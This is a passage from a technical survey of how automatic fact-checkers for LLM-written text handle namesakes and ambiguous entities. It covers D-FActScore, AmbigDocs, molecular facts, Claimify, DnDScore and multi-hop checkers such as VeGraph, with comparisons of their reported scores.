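| Born in Vancouver | The historian | Supported | Supported |
| Son of the journalist Alice Hemming | The historian | Supported | Supported |
| Raised in England from the age of two months | The historian | Supported | Supported |
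| Attended Clapham Grammar School | Another Hemming | Supported | Not supported |
| Took a physics degree at Magdalen College, Oxford | A politician born in 1960 | Supported | Not supported |

A reader would put all seven claims in one group. The historian's page supports the most claims, so the group is linked to him and the last two claims fail. The other five make up 71% of the claims, which matches the D-FActScore that Chiang and Lee report for the text. They report a FActScore of 100% for the same text.

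The pupil of Clapham Grammar School is unnamed. He may be Edward John Hemming, a politician in nineteenth-century Quebec, although his brother George also attended the school. If he is either brother, the retriever returned text about someone whose name only resembled the one in the request.

### What the annotators found

Chiang and Lee hired three freelance fact checkers to label 300 biographies, 100 each from Llama-13b-chat, Tulu (another open model of the same size) and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They first decided how many individuals each text described, ignoring anything they already knew. They then linked each individual to one of the Wikipedia pages supplied and checked the claims about that person against the page. They also recorded whether any other page supported a claim, which gives the ordinary FActScore for the same text.

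| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic | Individuals a reader sees / real people (human count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.2 / 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 1.0 / 1.7 |
| Tulu | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 / 1.7 |

Llama lost 16.4 points when each individual it described had to match one real person. It almost always wrote what looked like a single biography, but the details came from 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually described the different people separately and lost 6.2 points.

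With human labels, the order of the two open models also depends on the metric. Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the texts and found that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps individual claims accurate. Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at distinguishing people with the same name.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the drop in Llama's score. On the same 300 texts, automatic FActScore already puts Tulu slightly ahead, so the ranking does not reverse. When Chiang and Lee ran the automatic version on all 500 names, Llama led Tulu on FActScore by 0.4 points when the worked examples in the prompt used ambiguous names, and trailed by 0.9 when they didn't. Tulu had the higher D-FActScore both times.

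Human agreement was also lowest on Llama's texts. Two annotators labelled the same ten texts from each model. They nearly always agreed on the number of individuals, but their labels for Llama's claims matched 74.4% of the time, compared with about 85% for the other two models. Merging could be part of the reason, because two annotators who choose different people as the central figure of a merged biography will disagree about most of its claims.

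### What the automatic version misses

The automatic version ranks the three models in the same order as the human D-FActScores, but it finds much less merging. It gives Llama 86.4%, 8 points above the human figure, which is a net difference of roughly 170 claims in 100 biographies at the average of 21 claims per text. The drop from FActScore to D-FActScore is 8.9 points with automatic scoring and 16.4 with human scoring, so a developer who relied on the automatic score would conclude that Llama confuses people about half as often as the annotators found.

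Grouping doesn't seem to be the main cause. GPT-3.5 did this step, and its average number of individuals per text was within 0.1 of the human count for every model.

The verifier is a more likely cause. If it accepted 98% of the claims that the annotators marked as supported and 44% of the others, those rates alone would turn both of Llama's human scores into almost exactly the automatic ones. This leniency would barely change FActScore, because only about 5% of Llama's claims are unsupported by that standard. Under D-FActScore, over 20% are unsupported, so the verifier has four times as many claims to accept wrongly. A different pair of rates would reproduce ChatGPT's scores, but no pair reproduces both of Tulu's.

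The linking rule is also lenient. The software chooses the page that gives the highest score, whereas annotators read the biography to decide who it was about.

Chiang and Lee compared human and automatic D-FActScores text by text and found a correlation of 0.75 overall and 0.51 for ChatGPT's texts alone. That is good enough to find badly merged texts in a large batch, but it doesn't measure how often the individual verdicts are right.

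### When a whole group goes wrong

An ordinary checker can choose a bad source for one claim and a good one for the next. D-FActScore chooses a source once per group of claims, so a single mistake can affect every claim about a person.

Suppose an invented text clearly separates two men called Daniel Moss and makes ten correct claims about each. If the grouping model puts all 20 claims in one group, the linker picks one man and the other's ten claims fail, so the text scores 50% instead of 100%. The opposite mistake is to split claims that a text attributes to one person, which hides that the text has merged two people. If the grouping model gives Dick Hanley's death its own group, the linker matches it to the football coach and the biography scores 100% again. A model with prior information about both Hanleys might well do this, even though it is instructed to use only the text.

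Chiang and Lee's results show a sign of this sensitivity. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5 in January 2024, Chiang and Lee repeated the extraction and grouping with ChatGPT on the same texts. For the texts that ChatGPT had written, the average number of groups fell from 2.2 to 2.0 and D-FActScore fell from 96.3% to 92.8%, while FActScore changed by only half a point. The new D-FActScore is very close to the human score of 92.1%, but that may be partly luck. If the new grouping wrongly joined some biographies, the resulting false rejections would have offset the verifier's false supports.

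Linking a text to the page that supports the most claims can also mark the wrong claims as unsupported. Suppose a text introduces Moss the engineer with three correct claims, then adds seven that are true only of Moss the chemist. The linker selects the chemist's page, so the text scores 70% and the three claims about the engineer, its intended subject, are marked as unsupported. A developer who deleted those three would be left with only the claims about the chemist.

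Linking is easier in AmbigBio because the candidates come from the same five passages that the writing model used, so the right person is almost certainly among them. A checker that receives a text of unknown origin must search for candidates itself, and retrievers have difficulty with namesakes.

Some false combinations don't come from shared names. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and no identities are confused, so D-FActScore would not catch the false "because". *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) addresses a related problem, true events arranged in a misleading order. It separates claims about events from lasting descriptions, then examines the order of the events.

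### Sources that nobody has sorted by person

D-FActScore needs a collection that is already divided by entity. Wikipedia is divided this way because editors give each person a separate page, but the web is not. Chiang and Lee give the example of checking a biography of a doctoral student who has no Wikipedia page. The checker finds a LinkedIn profile and several pages listing academic papers, all under the student's name. Before it can verify anything, it has to work out which of these pages are about the same person, for example by following a link from the profile to a personal homepage. Chiang and Lee leave that problem to future work.

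Some recent tools identify the person before they collect sources. *mimeo* (2026), which gathers a public expert's work from the web, first uses one search and one language model call to check whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks the right person, or the program stops if no user is present. As with FActScore's page lookup, a human chooses the entity, which is sensible for one expert but impractical for thousands of generated texts that each name several people.

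*Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) looks for the problem at a later stage. Language models check each claim about an official against archived sources to catch wrong institutions, wrong dates and facts that belong to another person. If the archived sources are themselves about the wrong person, the check could confirm the mistake.

Another approach is to rewrite each claim to name the right person, so that the checker can search for "Dick Hanley the swimmer". But when a biography merges people with the same name, the rewriting step has to determine which Hanley died in 1970, the same problem D-FActScore's grouping is meant to solve.

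### AmbigDocs and the evidence on newer models

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, ran a much larger study of how the writing model merges entities that share a name. They built 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, covering schools, bridges and railway stations as well as people. Each question contains one ambiguous name and has about three correct answers on average. In the main test they gave the model the passages containing those answers, so bad results could not be due to a failed search.

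One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The smallest Llama 2 model answered that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 named both men and gave each his own dates.

Lee, Ye and Choi sort answers into five types. A complete answer gives every correct answer with the right full name, and a partial one does this for only some of the entities. An ambiguous answer gives one correct answer without making clear whom it concerns, and a merged answer combines several. The fifth type is no answer. GPT-4 gave complete answers to 38% of the questions, or 58% after seeing two worked examples. Mistral 7B, a small open model, went from 33% to 43%.

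The models could find the facts when only one person was involved. All five scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on a measure of whether an answer pairs the right entity with the right fact when they were given a single passage, but none reached 0.5 when they were given all the relevant passages together.

The automatic sorting has two weaknesses. "Merged" covers whatever fits no other category, so it includes some answers that name one person properly and leave another unnamed. The software also looks only for the expected words, so an answer with the two senators' dates swapped would count as complete. Lee, Ye and Choi found no swapped answers among the 600 they read.

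Nobody appears to have published a rerun of AmbigBio or D-FActScore on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures for Llama, Tulu and ChatGPT are a poor guide to how often current models merge people. The checker's error doesn't depend on how old the writing model is, because any checker that accepts evidence from either Hanley's page will pass the same false biography.

The closest thing to a replication is *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which tested three later models on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. With all the passages in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave every correct answer to 54.2% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini to 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B to 41.2%. When separate copies of a model each read one passage and then debated the answer, the scores rose to 58.2%, 63.0% and 52.7%.

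These figures can't show whether merging has become rarer. The scoring rule requires all the correct answers to appear, but doesn't check that each is attached to the right person, so the old Llama answer about Senator Grundy's two terms would count as correct. A test by Wang and colleagues is more informative about namesakes. Using questions with two correct answers, they increased the number of documents supporting one answer from one to three and left the other with one. Accuracy fell by up to 8% when the model read all the documents in one prompt, and they concluded that it tended to drop the answer with less support. A little-known person who shares a name with a famous one is at the same disadvantage, because fewer documents describe them.

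*DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5, the newest model in any of these tests, a Wikipedia search tool and questions that take several steps to answer, such as which actors in a particular film have won an Academy Award. GPT-5 found 71% of the correct answers when the names were unambiguous and 48% when a name was shared. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so shared names may not explain the whole drop. Prompting GPT-5 to clarify the ambiguous name before answering raised the 48% by 13 points.

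In both sets, more than 90% of the answers that GPT-5 did give were correct, which suggests that its main fault was leaving people out. Similarly, an answer that gives the cast of only one film called *Heat* is incomplete, but the film it describes is real. Ji and colleagues did not ask for biographies, which combine many details about one person and so give a model more chances to include a detail from a namesake.

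## Molecular facts: rewriting claims so that they name the right entity

A checker sometimes picks the wrong page because the claim omits the detail that identified the person. Suppose a generated text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, wrongly says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The extractor turns this into "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". An athlete of the same name did win one, so her page supports the claim. The full text makes clear that it means the footballer, but the search engine and the verifier receive only the extracted claim.

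*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses this example to argue that fully atomic claims are the wrong unit for fact checking. It proposes using molecular facts instead, which are claims with just enough context to identify their subject.

### Enough context, but no more

The extractor could refer to Jansson at three levels of detail.

| How the claim names her | Whom it could mean | What a supporting document must establish besides the medal |
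|---|---|---|
| Ann Jansson | The footballer or the athlete | Nothing |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer | The footballer | That she is the footballer |
| Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer and Hammarby IF player born on 6 May 1957 | The footballer | That she is the footballer, her club and her date of birth |

The bare name is too vague, and the longest version is too hard to verify, because few documents about Jansson give her date of birth. Gunjal and Durrett express these two faults as criteria. Let c be a claim from a text r, written in response to a prompt x, and let I(c | x, r) be what c means to someone who has read x and r.

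- **Decontextuality:** the rewritten claim m, read alone, must mean I(c | x, r).
- **Minimality:** among the rewrites that satisfy decontextuality, choose the m with the largest |E(m)|, where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m.

By these criteria, "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is better than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player". Both identify him, but more documents will confirm that he plays rugby than that he played for one particular club.

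Minimality only makes sense once a rewrite has satisfied decontextuality. On its own, it would favour the bare name, because more documents support a vaguer claim. It also can't be used to choose between rewrites of a false claim. No accurate document says that the footballer won an athletics medal, so E(m) is empty for every rewrite that means the footballer. Nobody can count E(m) across the whole web, so in practice a rewriter has to guess which identifying details documents usually mention.

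### Two calls to a language model

Gunjal and Durrett's method makes this guess in two steps, both with GPT-4 Turbo. In the first, the model names the main subject of the claim and lists, from memory, other people or things with the same name. It then picks the type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession, location or year of birth, or returns "None" if it listed no namesakes. The worked example in the prompt, about the film producer David Heyman, uses occupation rather than nationality because the other David Heyman is also British.

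In the second step, the model rewrites the claim using the chosen type of detail and the whole generated text. "He is best known for hosting CBS News Sunday Morning" becomes a claim about "Charles Osgood, the commentator", which distinguishes him from a psychologist called Charles E. Osgood.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that the method relies on the model's memory instead of the text, which could introduce mistakes. This is only partly fair, because the second step takes the identifying detail from the text. But whether a claim gets any detail does depend on the model's memory. A model that recalls only one Daniel Moss, the footballer, would return "None" for a claim about the engineer, and the claim would go to the search engine with the bare name. The method is therefore likely to fail most often for obscure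 people, whom retrievers also tend to miss.

### Right verdicts on the right person's page

Gunjal and Durrett tested the method on 726 human-labelled claims from AmbigBio, the set of biographies generated from ambiguous names. For each claim, a verifier checked the Wikipedia pages of the people who share the name, one page at a time. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and any support came only from the right person's page.

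"Molecular Facts" compares its rewritten claims with three alternatives: the atomic claims as extracted, claims rewritten with a simple prompt that asks a model to add context from the text, and claims rewritten with the prompt from SAFE, a 2024 checker that searches Google for evidence.

| Version of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average length in words |
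|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three kinds of rewriting helped, and the simple prompt helped most overall. Molecular facts did best on unsupported claims, but only by a small margin. Judging by the percentages, the sample had only 116 unsupported claims, of which the verifier correctly rejected 45 in molecular form, 39 after simple rewriting and 26 in atomic form. Even with molecular facts, it accepted more than 60% of the unsupported claims.

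The errors fall into four groups according to which pages the verifier accepted as evidence. The figures below are shares of all 726 claims.

| Version of the claim | Supported claim, accepted on several people's pages | Supported claim, accepted only on the wrong page | Supported claim, accepted on no page | Unsupported claim, accepted on at least one page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 16.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
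| Simple rewriting | 7.9% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 12.0% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Molecular | 9.2% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 9.8% |

When the verifier accepts a supported claim based on several pages or the wrong one, the verdict is right but the evidence is wrong. If the test had counted only verdicts, accuracy would have been 85.8% for atomic claims and 85.4% for molecular facts, with the other two methods within a point of these. Accepting every claim would have scored 84%. Rewriting therefore hardly changed how many verdicts were right, and nearly all of the improvement came from more verdicts being based on the right page.

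Whether it matters that a checker cites a source about the wrong person depends on what the checker is for. A ranking of models uses only the verdicts, but a reader who follows a citation will notice if the source is about someone else. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence calling Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", from which an extractor produces "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could find a building architect called John Miller, and the checker would correctly mark the claim as supported while citing the wrong man.

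Rewriting atomic claims as molecular facts reduced false supports from 12.4% to 9.8% of claims but raised false rejections from 1.8% to 4.8%. As a result, a checker that accepts a claim when any of the pages supports it would report a factual precision of 89.0% instead of 94.6%, which is closer to the 84.0% from the human labels.

The accuracy figures also do not measure minimality, on which the simple prompt does badly. Gunjal and Durrett read 25 claims rewritten by each method and judged 52% of the molecular facts to be both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the simple prompt. SAFE never added too much but left 76% of its claims ambiguous, whereas the simple prompt added too much to 56%. These shares are rough because each method had only 25 claims, but the difference in how often SAFE and the simple prompt added too much is too large to be chance.

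The dataset supplied the candidate pages, so the test measures whether a verifier can recognise the right page, not whether a retriever would find it. Including "footballer" in a query should help a retriever, but Gunjal and Durrett did not run the method in a complete checker.

### The entity switch point

Merged biographies are hardest to rewrite where the text changes from one person to another. Gunjal and Durrett use the term "entity switch point" for a claim that draws on facts about person B when every earlier sentence was about person A. One such point in the biography of John Hemming discussed above is the claim about a physics degree. The text has introduced a historian, but the degree belongs to a politician. A good rewriter would produce "John Hemming, the historian, took a physics degree", which the historian's page would not support.

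In an appendix, Gunjal and Durrett measured accuracy at different distances from the switch, using the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every method did much worse at the switch. The simple prompt and SAFE's prompt did worse there than no rewriting, and molecular facts did 3.5% better than SAFE's prompt. The paper doesn't explain why rewriting can reduce accuracy here. The rewriter may take its identifying detail from the nearest sentence, which describes the politician, and so turn a false claim about the historian into a true one about the politician.

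Accuracy at the switch was significantly better when the model received Wikipedia's descriptions of everyone with the name and had to choose one identifying fact about the person introduced first. It then added that fact to every claim until the text explicitly introduced someone new. This suggests that the difficulty comes partly from rewriting claims one at a time, which D-FActScore's grouping avoids.

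### When a side detail sinks a true claim

Each detail that a rewriter adds is one more thing for the verifier to check. Suppose a text makes ten true claims about Moss the engineer and gets his year of birth wrong. Its factual precision is 10 out of 11, or 91%. If the rewriter adds that wrong year to every claim to identify him, a strict verifier rejects all 11 and the precision falls to zero.

Gunjal and Durrett estimated how often added details cause this kind of loss. They extracted atomic facts from 812 claims in ChatGPT's answers to a range of questions, then rewrote the facts with the simple prompt and with SAFE's prompt. They looked for rewrites that included a second fact. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album came out in 2018, which adds the fact that the album is a compilation. For each such rewrite, a language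 model wrote an article that contained the answer's other facts but not the added one. If the article supported the original claim but not the rewritten one, the added detail had changed the verdict.

This happened to 3.9% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simple prompt. Gunjal and Durrett read these cases and found that some of the additions were necessary, such as "in the US" in a claim about the deadline for paying taxes. Excluding those cases, 1.7% of claims were non-minimal with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt. At these rates, biographies with 30 claims each would average about one non-minimal claim per two biographies with SAFE's prompt and about three per biography with the simple prompt.

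These rates measure how many claims are vulnerable, not how many a checker would lose in practice, because the articles were written specifically to leave the detail out. Gunjal and Durrett did not test molecular facts in this experiment. But when they read 25 claims, they found too much detail in 24% of the molecular facts, so the method is probably vulnerable too.

One remedy is to score the added details separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) splits a complex claim into a core statement and its qualifiers, and counts the core statement and each qualifier as one unit. A claim about France's population "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments" has three units, so a wrong year lowers its score by a third instead of reducing it to zero. On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, the average error per biography was 9.2 to 10.1 points when each claim passed or failed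 as a whole, and 7.9 to 8.5 points when the units were scored separately.

Partial credit works better for dates and conditions than for identities. Under TriQua's rules, a general property of the subject that does not modify the core statement becomes a separate claim. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" would probably split into "Ann Jansson is a Swedish footballer" and "Ann Jansson won a medal". The second claim no longer identifies the footballer, so it fits the page of the athlete with the same name. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the checker was given only the Wikipedia article on each biography's subject.

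### One ambiguous name per claim

Gunjal and Durrett assume that a claim usually contains only one ambiguous entity. This holds in AmbigBio, where each text is about one name, but it fails for much ordinary writing. One claim in the invented prize report is "Ines Varga shared the 2026 Corwen Prize with Daniel Moss". Its main subject is Varga, who has no namesake, so the first step would return "None". The second step would then not be told to specify which of the three men called Daniel Moss is meant.

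Running the method once for each name would fix this, but each added detail makes the claim less minimal and can rule out documents that would otherwise support it. A report on the ceremony may call Moss a bridge engineer without giving Varga's profession, while a profile of Varga may mention Moss only by name. If each identifying detail appears in 80% of the documents that would otherwise support a claim, independently of the others, a claim with one detail keeps 80% of its possible sources and a claim with three keeps 51%. Satisfying both criteria therefore gets harder as a claim names more entities.

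Claims can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to names. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to examine 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from answers to everyday questions, and found 12.7% of them incomplete. Only 38% of the incomplete facts had an ambiguous entity, so naming every entity correctly would not have completed most of them. A more common problem, found in 51%, was a lost condition, as when an answer says that the gold price could fall by 20–50% if demand for jewellery disappeared and the extracted fact omits that condition.

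Dropping a condition from a claim can reverse the verdict, just as naming the wrong person can. *Claimify*, a post on Microsoft's research site, gives the example of a sentence saying the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries broke their obligations. Without that condition, the claim looks false, because a search finds plenty of evidence that the organisation works to reduce barriers.

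### Claimify: leaving out what it cannot interpret

Gunjal and Durrett's rewriter always picks one reading of a claim. Claimify, the extraction system that Metropolitansky and Larson built at Microsoft, can discard an ambiguous sentence instead. It splits the answer to a question into sentences and removes unverifiable content, such as opinions. A language model then looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning and decides whether readers would agree on the right interpretation, given the question and the preceding five sentences. If they would, Claimify clarifies the sentence and extracts claims from it. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

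Microsoft gives the example of an answer in which the U.N. found that contaminated water had made many residents of Derna, Libya, ill, "highlighting the need for improved water management". Claimify extracted nothing from this sentence because it was unclear whether the U.N. or the writer drew the final conclusion. The checker therefore never tests whether the water made people ill, although that part of the sentence is clear.

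Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable pieces of information, and 99.0% of its claims followed from the text. The coverage test excluded sentences that Claimify had dropped as ambiguous, so the 87.6% does not include this loss. The loss seems to have been small, because the test excluded 9% of the sentences and 8% were already invalid for other reasons, such as being fragments. That leaves about 1% excluded only for ambiguity. Texts with more names and events might lose more.

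Dropping ambiguous sentences can raise or lower the score. If 30 of a text's 40 claims are supported, its factual precision is 75%. Leaving out five claims from ambiguous sentences raises the score to 86% if all five are unsupported and lowers it to 71% if all five are supported. A model could also score higher by writing vaguely whenever it is unsure, much as models can raise their FActScore by refusing to write about obscure people. Anyone who uses Claimify for scoring should publish the share of sentences it dropped.

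Claimify also checks whether readers of the text would agree on who is meant. This is a different kind of ambiguity from the one that causes errors with namesakes. The merged Dick Hanley biography appears to describe one man, so its readers would agree, and Claimify would probably find nothing to resolve and extract claims with the bare name. The name is ambiguous only in Wikipedia, where two men have it.

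To test whether missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson compared each extracted claim with a version containing as much context as possible. They searched for evidence for both versions and recorded whether the verdicts agreed. Across the four extractors and two search engines they tried, the verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims. In another 7% to 10%, both versions were supported, but the evidence found for the extracted claim did not support the version with more context. Cases like Miller's would fall into this second group.

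Claimify had the best overall result, but its lead was small. With Google, 80.6% of its claims had a desirable outcome, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for the others. Some verdicts may also differ because the longer version of a claim gives the verifier more details to reject. In about 6% of cases, searching with the shorter claim found evidence that supported both versions, while searching with the longer claim found no support for it.

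### DnDScore: giving the verifier the claim and its context

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) show in *DNDSCORE* that splitting and rewriting conflict. Splitting isolates one piece of information, but rewriting adds others back, so it is unclear which part the verifier should check. Their method, DnDScore, gives the verifier both the atomic claim and its context. The verifier checks only the claim and uses the context to interpret it.

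In Jansson's case, the claim would be that she won a medal, and the context would be that she is the Swedish footballer born in 1957. A verifier that follows the instructions should reject the athlete's page as evidence, because it describes someone else. It could also accept a match report as evidence for a true claim about the footballer, even if the report never gives her date of birth. This avoids the main drawback of longer claims without removing any sentences from the check.

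The effect on the score depends on which pages the verifier receives. If it has the right page, it should make fewer false rejections than it would with a long rewritten claim. If it has only a namesake's page, the context can prevent false support, as *CoVer*'s guard does, but it cannot lead the verifier to support a true claim unless the checker also uses the context in its search. Scores from two checkers that treat context differently are therefore hard to compare, even when both use the same definition of factual precision.

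Metropolitansky and Larson rebuilt DnDScore's extraction step from the published description and ran it on the Copilot answers. It captured 92.2% of the verifiable information, more than Claimify, but only 89.1% of its claims followed from the text. It also extracted claims from 97% of the sentences that annotators had judged to contain no factual claim, partly because its prompt has no instructions for such sentences. A checker would probably fail to find support for many of these extra claims, which would lower the score of even a factually correct text.

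## Claims that join several entities: Verify-in-the-Graph and EAVer

Rewording a claim to name the right person helps most when a single document is enough to check it, but the evidence for claims that relate one entity to another is often spread over several pages. Pavlíček and colleagues constructed the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it requires three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

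Searching for this claim should find the first passage, which names Acme. The second passage shares little with the claim besides the word "born", and the third shares only "France", which appears in many other documents. The claim mentions neither Mira nor Alder, so the checker can't search for them until it has read something else. By contrast, a claim about one entity, such as "Mira was born in Alder", usually uses the same words as its source.

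The checker can also pick the wrong entity at three points in the chain. If it starts from a different company called Acme, the later steps can work correctly, and the verifier will still read accurate passages about the wrong founder.

### Finding every document

Suppose a checker finds each of the three passages with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then finds all three with probability 0.9³, or about 73% of the time. A strict verifier would reject about 27% of true claims that need all three passages, compared with 10% of true claims that need only one.

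The misses are probably not independent, though, and the dependence could make finding all three passages more or less likely. A checker that has found Mira's name is much more likely to find her birthplace than one that hasn't, so misses tend to fall on the same claims. If they always did, the checker would find all three passages 90% of the time. But the checker that Pavlíček and colleagues built gives the verifier at most eight passages and selects them again whenever new ones arrive, so a new passage can push out one that the chain needs. If no two misses fell on the same claim, the checker would find all three passages only 70% of the time.

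The figure of 0.9 is probably a bigger problem than the assumption of independence, because a page is harder to find when the claim doesn't name it. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) measured this in *HoVer* with about 26,000 claims based on Wikipedia. They started with claims that needed two articles, then had people replace a name with a description from another article. A claim about the racing driver Patrick Carpentier became one about "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season", so a checker has to find the page on that season to learn who the claim is about.

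The table shows how often a simple word-matching retriever found every article that a supported claim needed. The last column gives a calculated rate, which assumes that each article has the same chance of being found as those for two-article claims (about 89%), independently of the others.

| Articles needed | All in the top 5 results | All in the top 100 results | Top 100, if every article were equally easy to find |
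|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 39.2% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 15.6% | 64.0% |

A current retriever should do better in every row. The gap between the last two columns comes largely from how the claims were made, because each replacement removes a name the retriever could have matched.

Most of this failure does not show up in verdict accuracy. The best complete checker in the study gave the right verdict on 67.6% of claims, but it also found at least one supporting sentence from every article needed for only 14.9% of claims. Half of the test claims are unsupported, so a checker that found no evidence and rejected every claim would still score 50%.

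The later checker in *CRAVE* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify the unnamed entities in a claim before searching for their pages. It found at least one annotated piece of evidence for 83% of claims needing two articles and 92% of those needing four, but the share of all annotated evidence that it found fell from 64% to 59%.

These figures also suggest that CRAVE's misses were concentrated in certain claims. If it had found each piece of evidence independently at those rates, it would have found at least one piece for 87% or more of the two-article claims and 97% of the four-article claims. Some claims may be harder than others, or missing one page may have kept CRAVE from finding the next. On four-article claims, CRAVE's accuracy was 72.9% with the annotated evidence and 65.8% with the evidence it retrieved.

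### Names that annotators could resolve

*FEVER*, an early benchmark paper, illustrates ambiguous names with the claim "David Beckham was with United". An annotator may readily accept a sentence about Beckham playing for Manchester United as support, but this assumes that "United" means the football club. Wikipedia has many other Uniteds, including United Airlines. Annotators could resolve the name easily because they knew the Wikipedia page of the claim's main entity. The paper argues that systems should use this information only in training and development, so a checker under test has to resolve "United" itself.

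The relation between the two names can help a checker identify both. The right page for Beckham shows which United is meant, but a checker that starts with another David Beckham may choose the wrong United as well.

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) recorded how often such problems arose. Annotators chose the main difficulty in checking each of 87,026 claims against Wikipedia. They chose combining evidence from several articles or sections for 14,100 claims (16%), and working out which entity a name meant for 1,754 (2%). An example of the second difficulty is a claim that Adam Smith played for Bristol Rovers, because Wikipedia lists four footballers called Adam Smith. Annotators could choose only one difficulty per claim, so the 2% excludes claims in which an ambiguous name was a secondary problem.

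The claim writers also tried to predict the main difficulty, but almost never foresaw an ambiguous name. Aly and colleagues think this is because they started from a page and never had to search for it. One claim was only that "Evans" had signed with the Cincinnati Bengals, an American football team. The annotator found DeQuin Evans by searching for the whole phrase about the signing.

FEVEROUS also contains some direct evidence that human verdicts depend on the source. When two people checked the same claim, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.92 when they chose identical evidence and 0.11 when they chose completely different evidence. Harder claims may lead people to both different evidence and different verdicts, so the choice of evidence may not explain the whole gap.

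### How Verify-in-the-Graph looks for missing names

*Verify-in-the-Graph* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) presents VeGraph, a checker that tries to identify unnamed entities before it judges a claim. A language model, Llama 3 70B, first turns the claim into triplets, each with two entities and the relation between them. It writes X₀, X₁ and so on for entities that the claim describes without naming. The Acme claim would become "X₀ founded Acme" and "X₀ was born in France".

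VeGraph then gathers the triplets that contain each unknown, and the model writes a question from one or more of them, such as "Who founded Acme?". The system retrieves up to 15 documents, and the model tries to extract a name from them. If it finds one, the name replaces the unknown throughout the graph, which can make the next question easier. If it returns nothing, the model sees the failed question and writes a new one from other details. VeGraph allows up to five rounds.

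One claim concerns a television show written by the creator of "The Borowitz Report" and starring two named actors. In the first round, VeGraph searched for a show starring both actors and found nothing, but it identified the creator as Andy Borowitz. In the second round, it used his name to search for the show he had written and found *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*.

Finally, VeGraph turns each unused triplet into a sentence, searches for evidence on it and verifies it. The claim is supported only if every triplet passes.

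This procedure would probably find Mira but could still fail on the Acme claim. The claim never refers to Alder, so the graph has no unknown for it. VeGraph would search for "Mira was born in France", which again shares only the country with the passage about Alder. Pham and colleagues did not test this example, so this is an inference from VeGraph's design. One of the search procedures that Pavlíček and colleagues tested can search for Mira's birthplace as a separate step, though repeated search did not consistently improve their results.

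### Results by number of rounds

Pham and colleagues tested VeGraph on 200 HoVer claims of each kind. The table gives Macro-F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores. It also includes ProgramFC, an earlier checker that plans its steps in advance. The ProgramFC results here combine five runs.

| Checker | Two articles | Three articles | Four articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeGraph, no rounds | 63.1 | 60.9 | 43.6 |
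| VeGraph, one round | 69.1 | 62.3 | 54.8 |
| VeGraph, two rounds | 69.7 | 63.8 | 57.3 |
| VeGraph, five rounds | 69.7 | 66.1 | 58.6 |
| ProgramFC, five runs | 71.5 | 65.9 | 53.2 |

One round of questions raised the score for four-article claims by 11 points, and four more rounds added another 4. The score for two-article claims did not rise after the second round, presumably because they contain fewer unknowns. With 200 claims in each column, each score has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so VeGraph's 5-point lead over ProgramFC on four-article claims is only suggestive.

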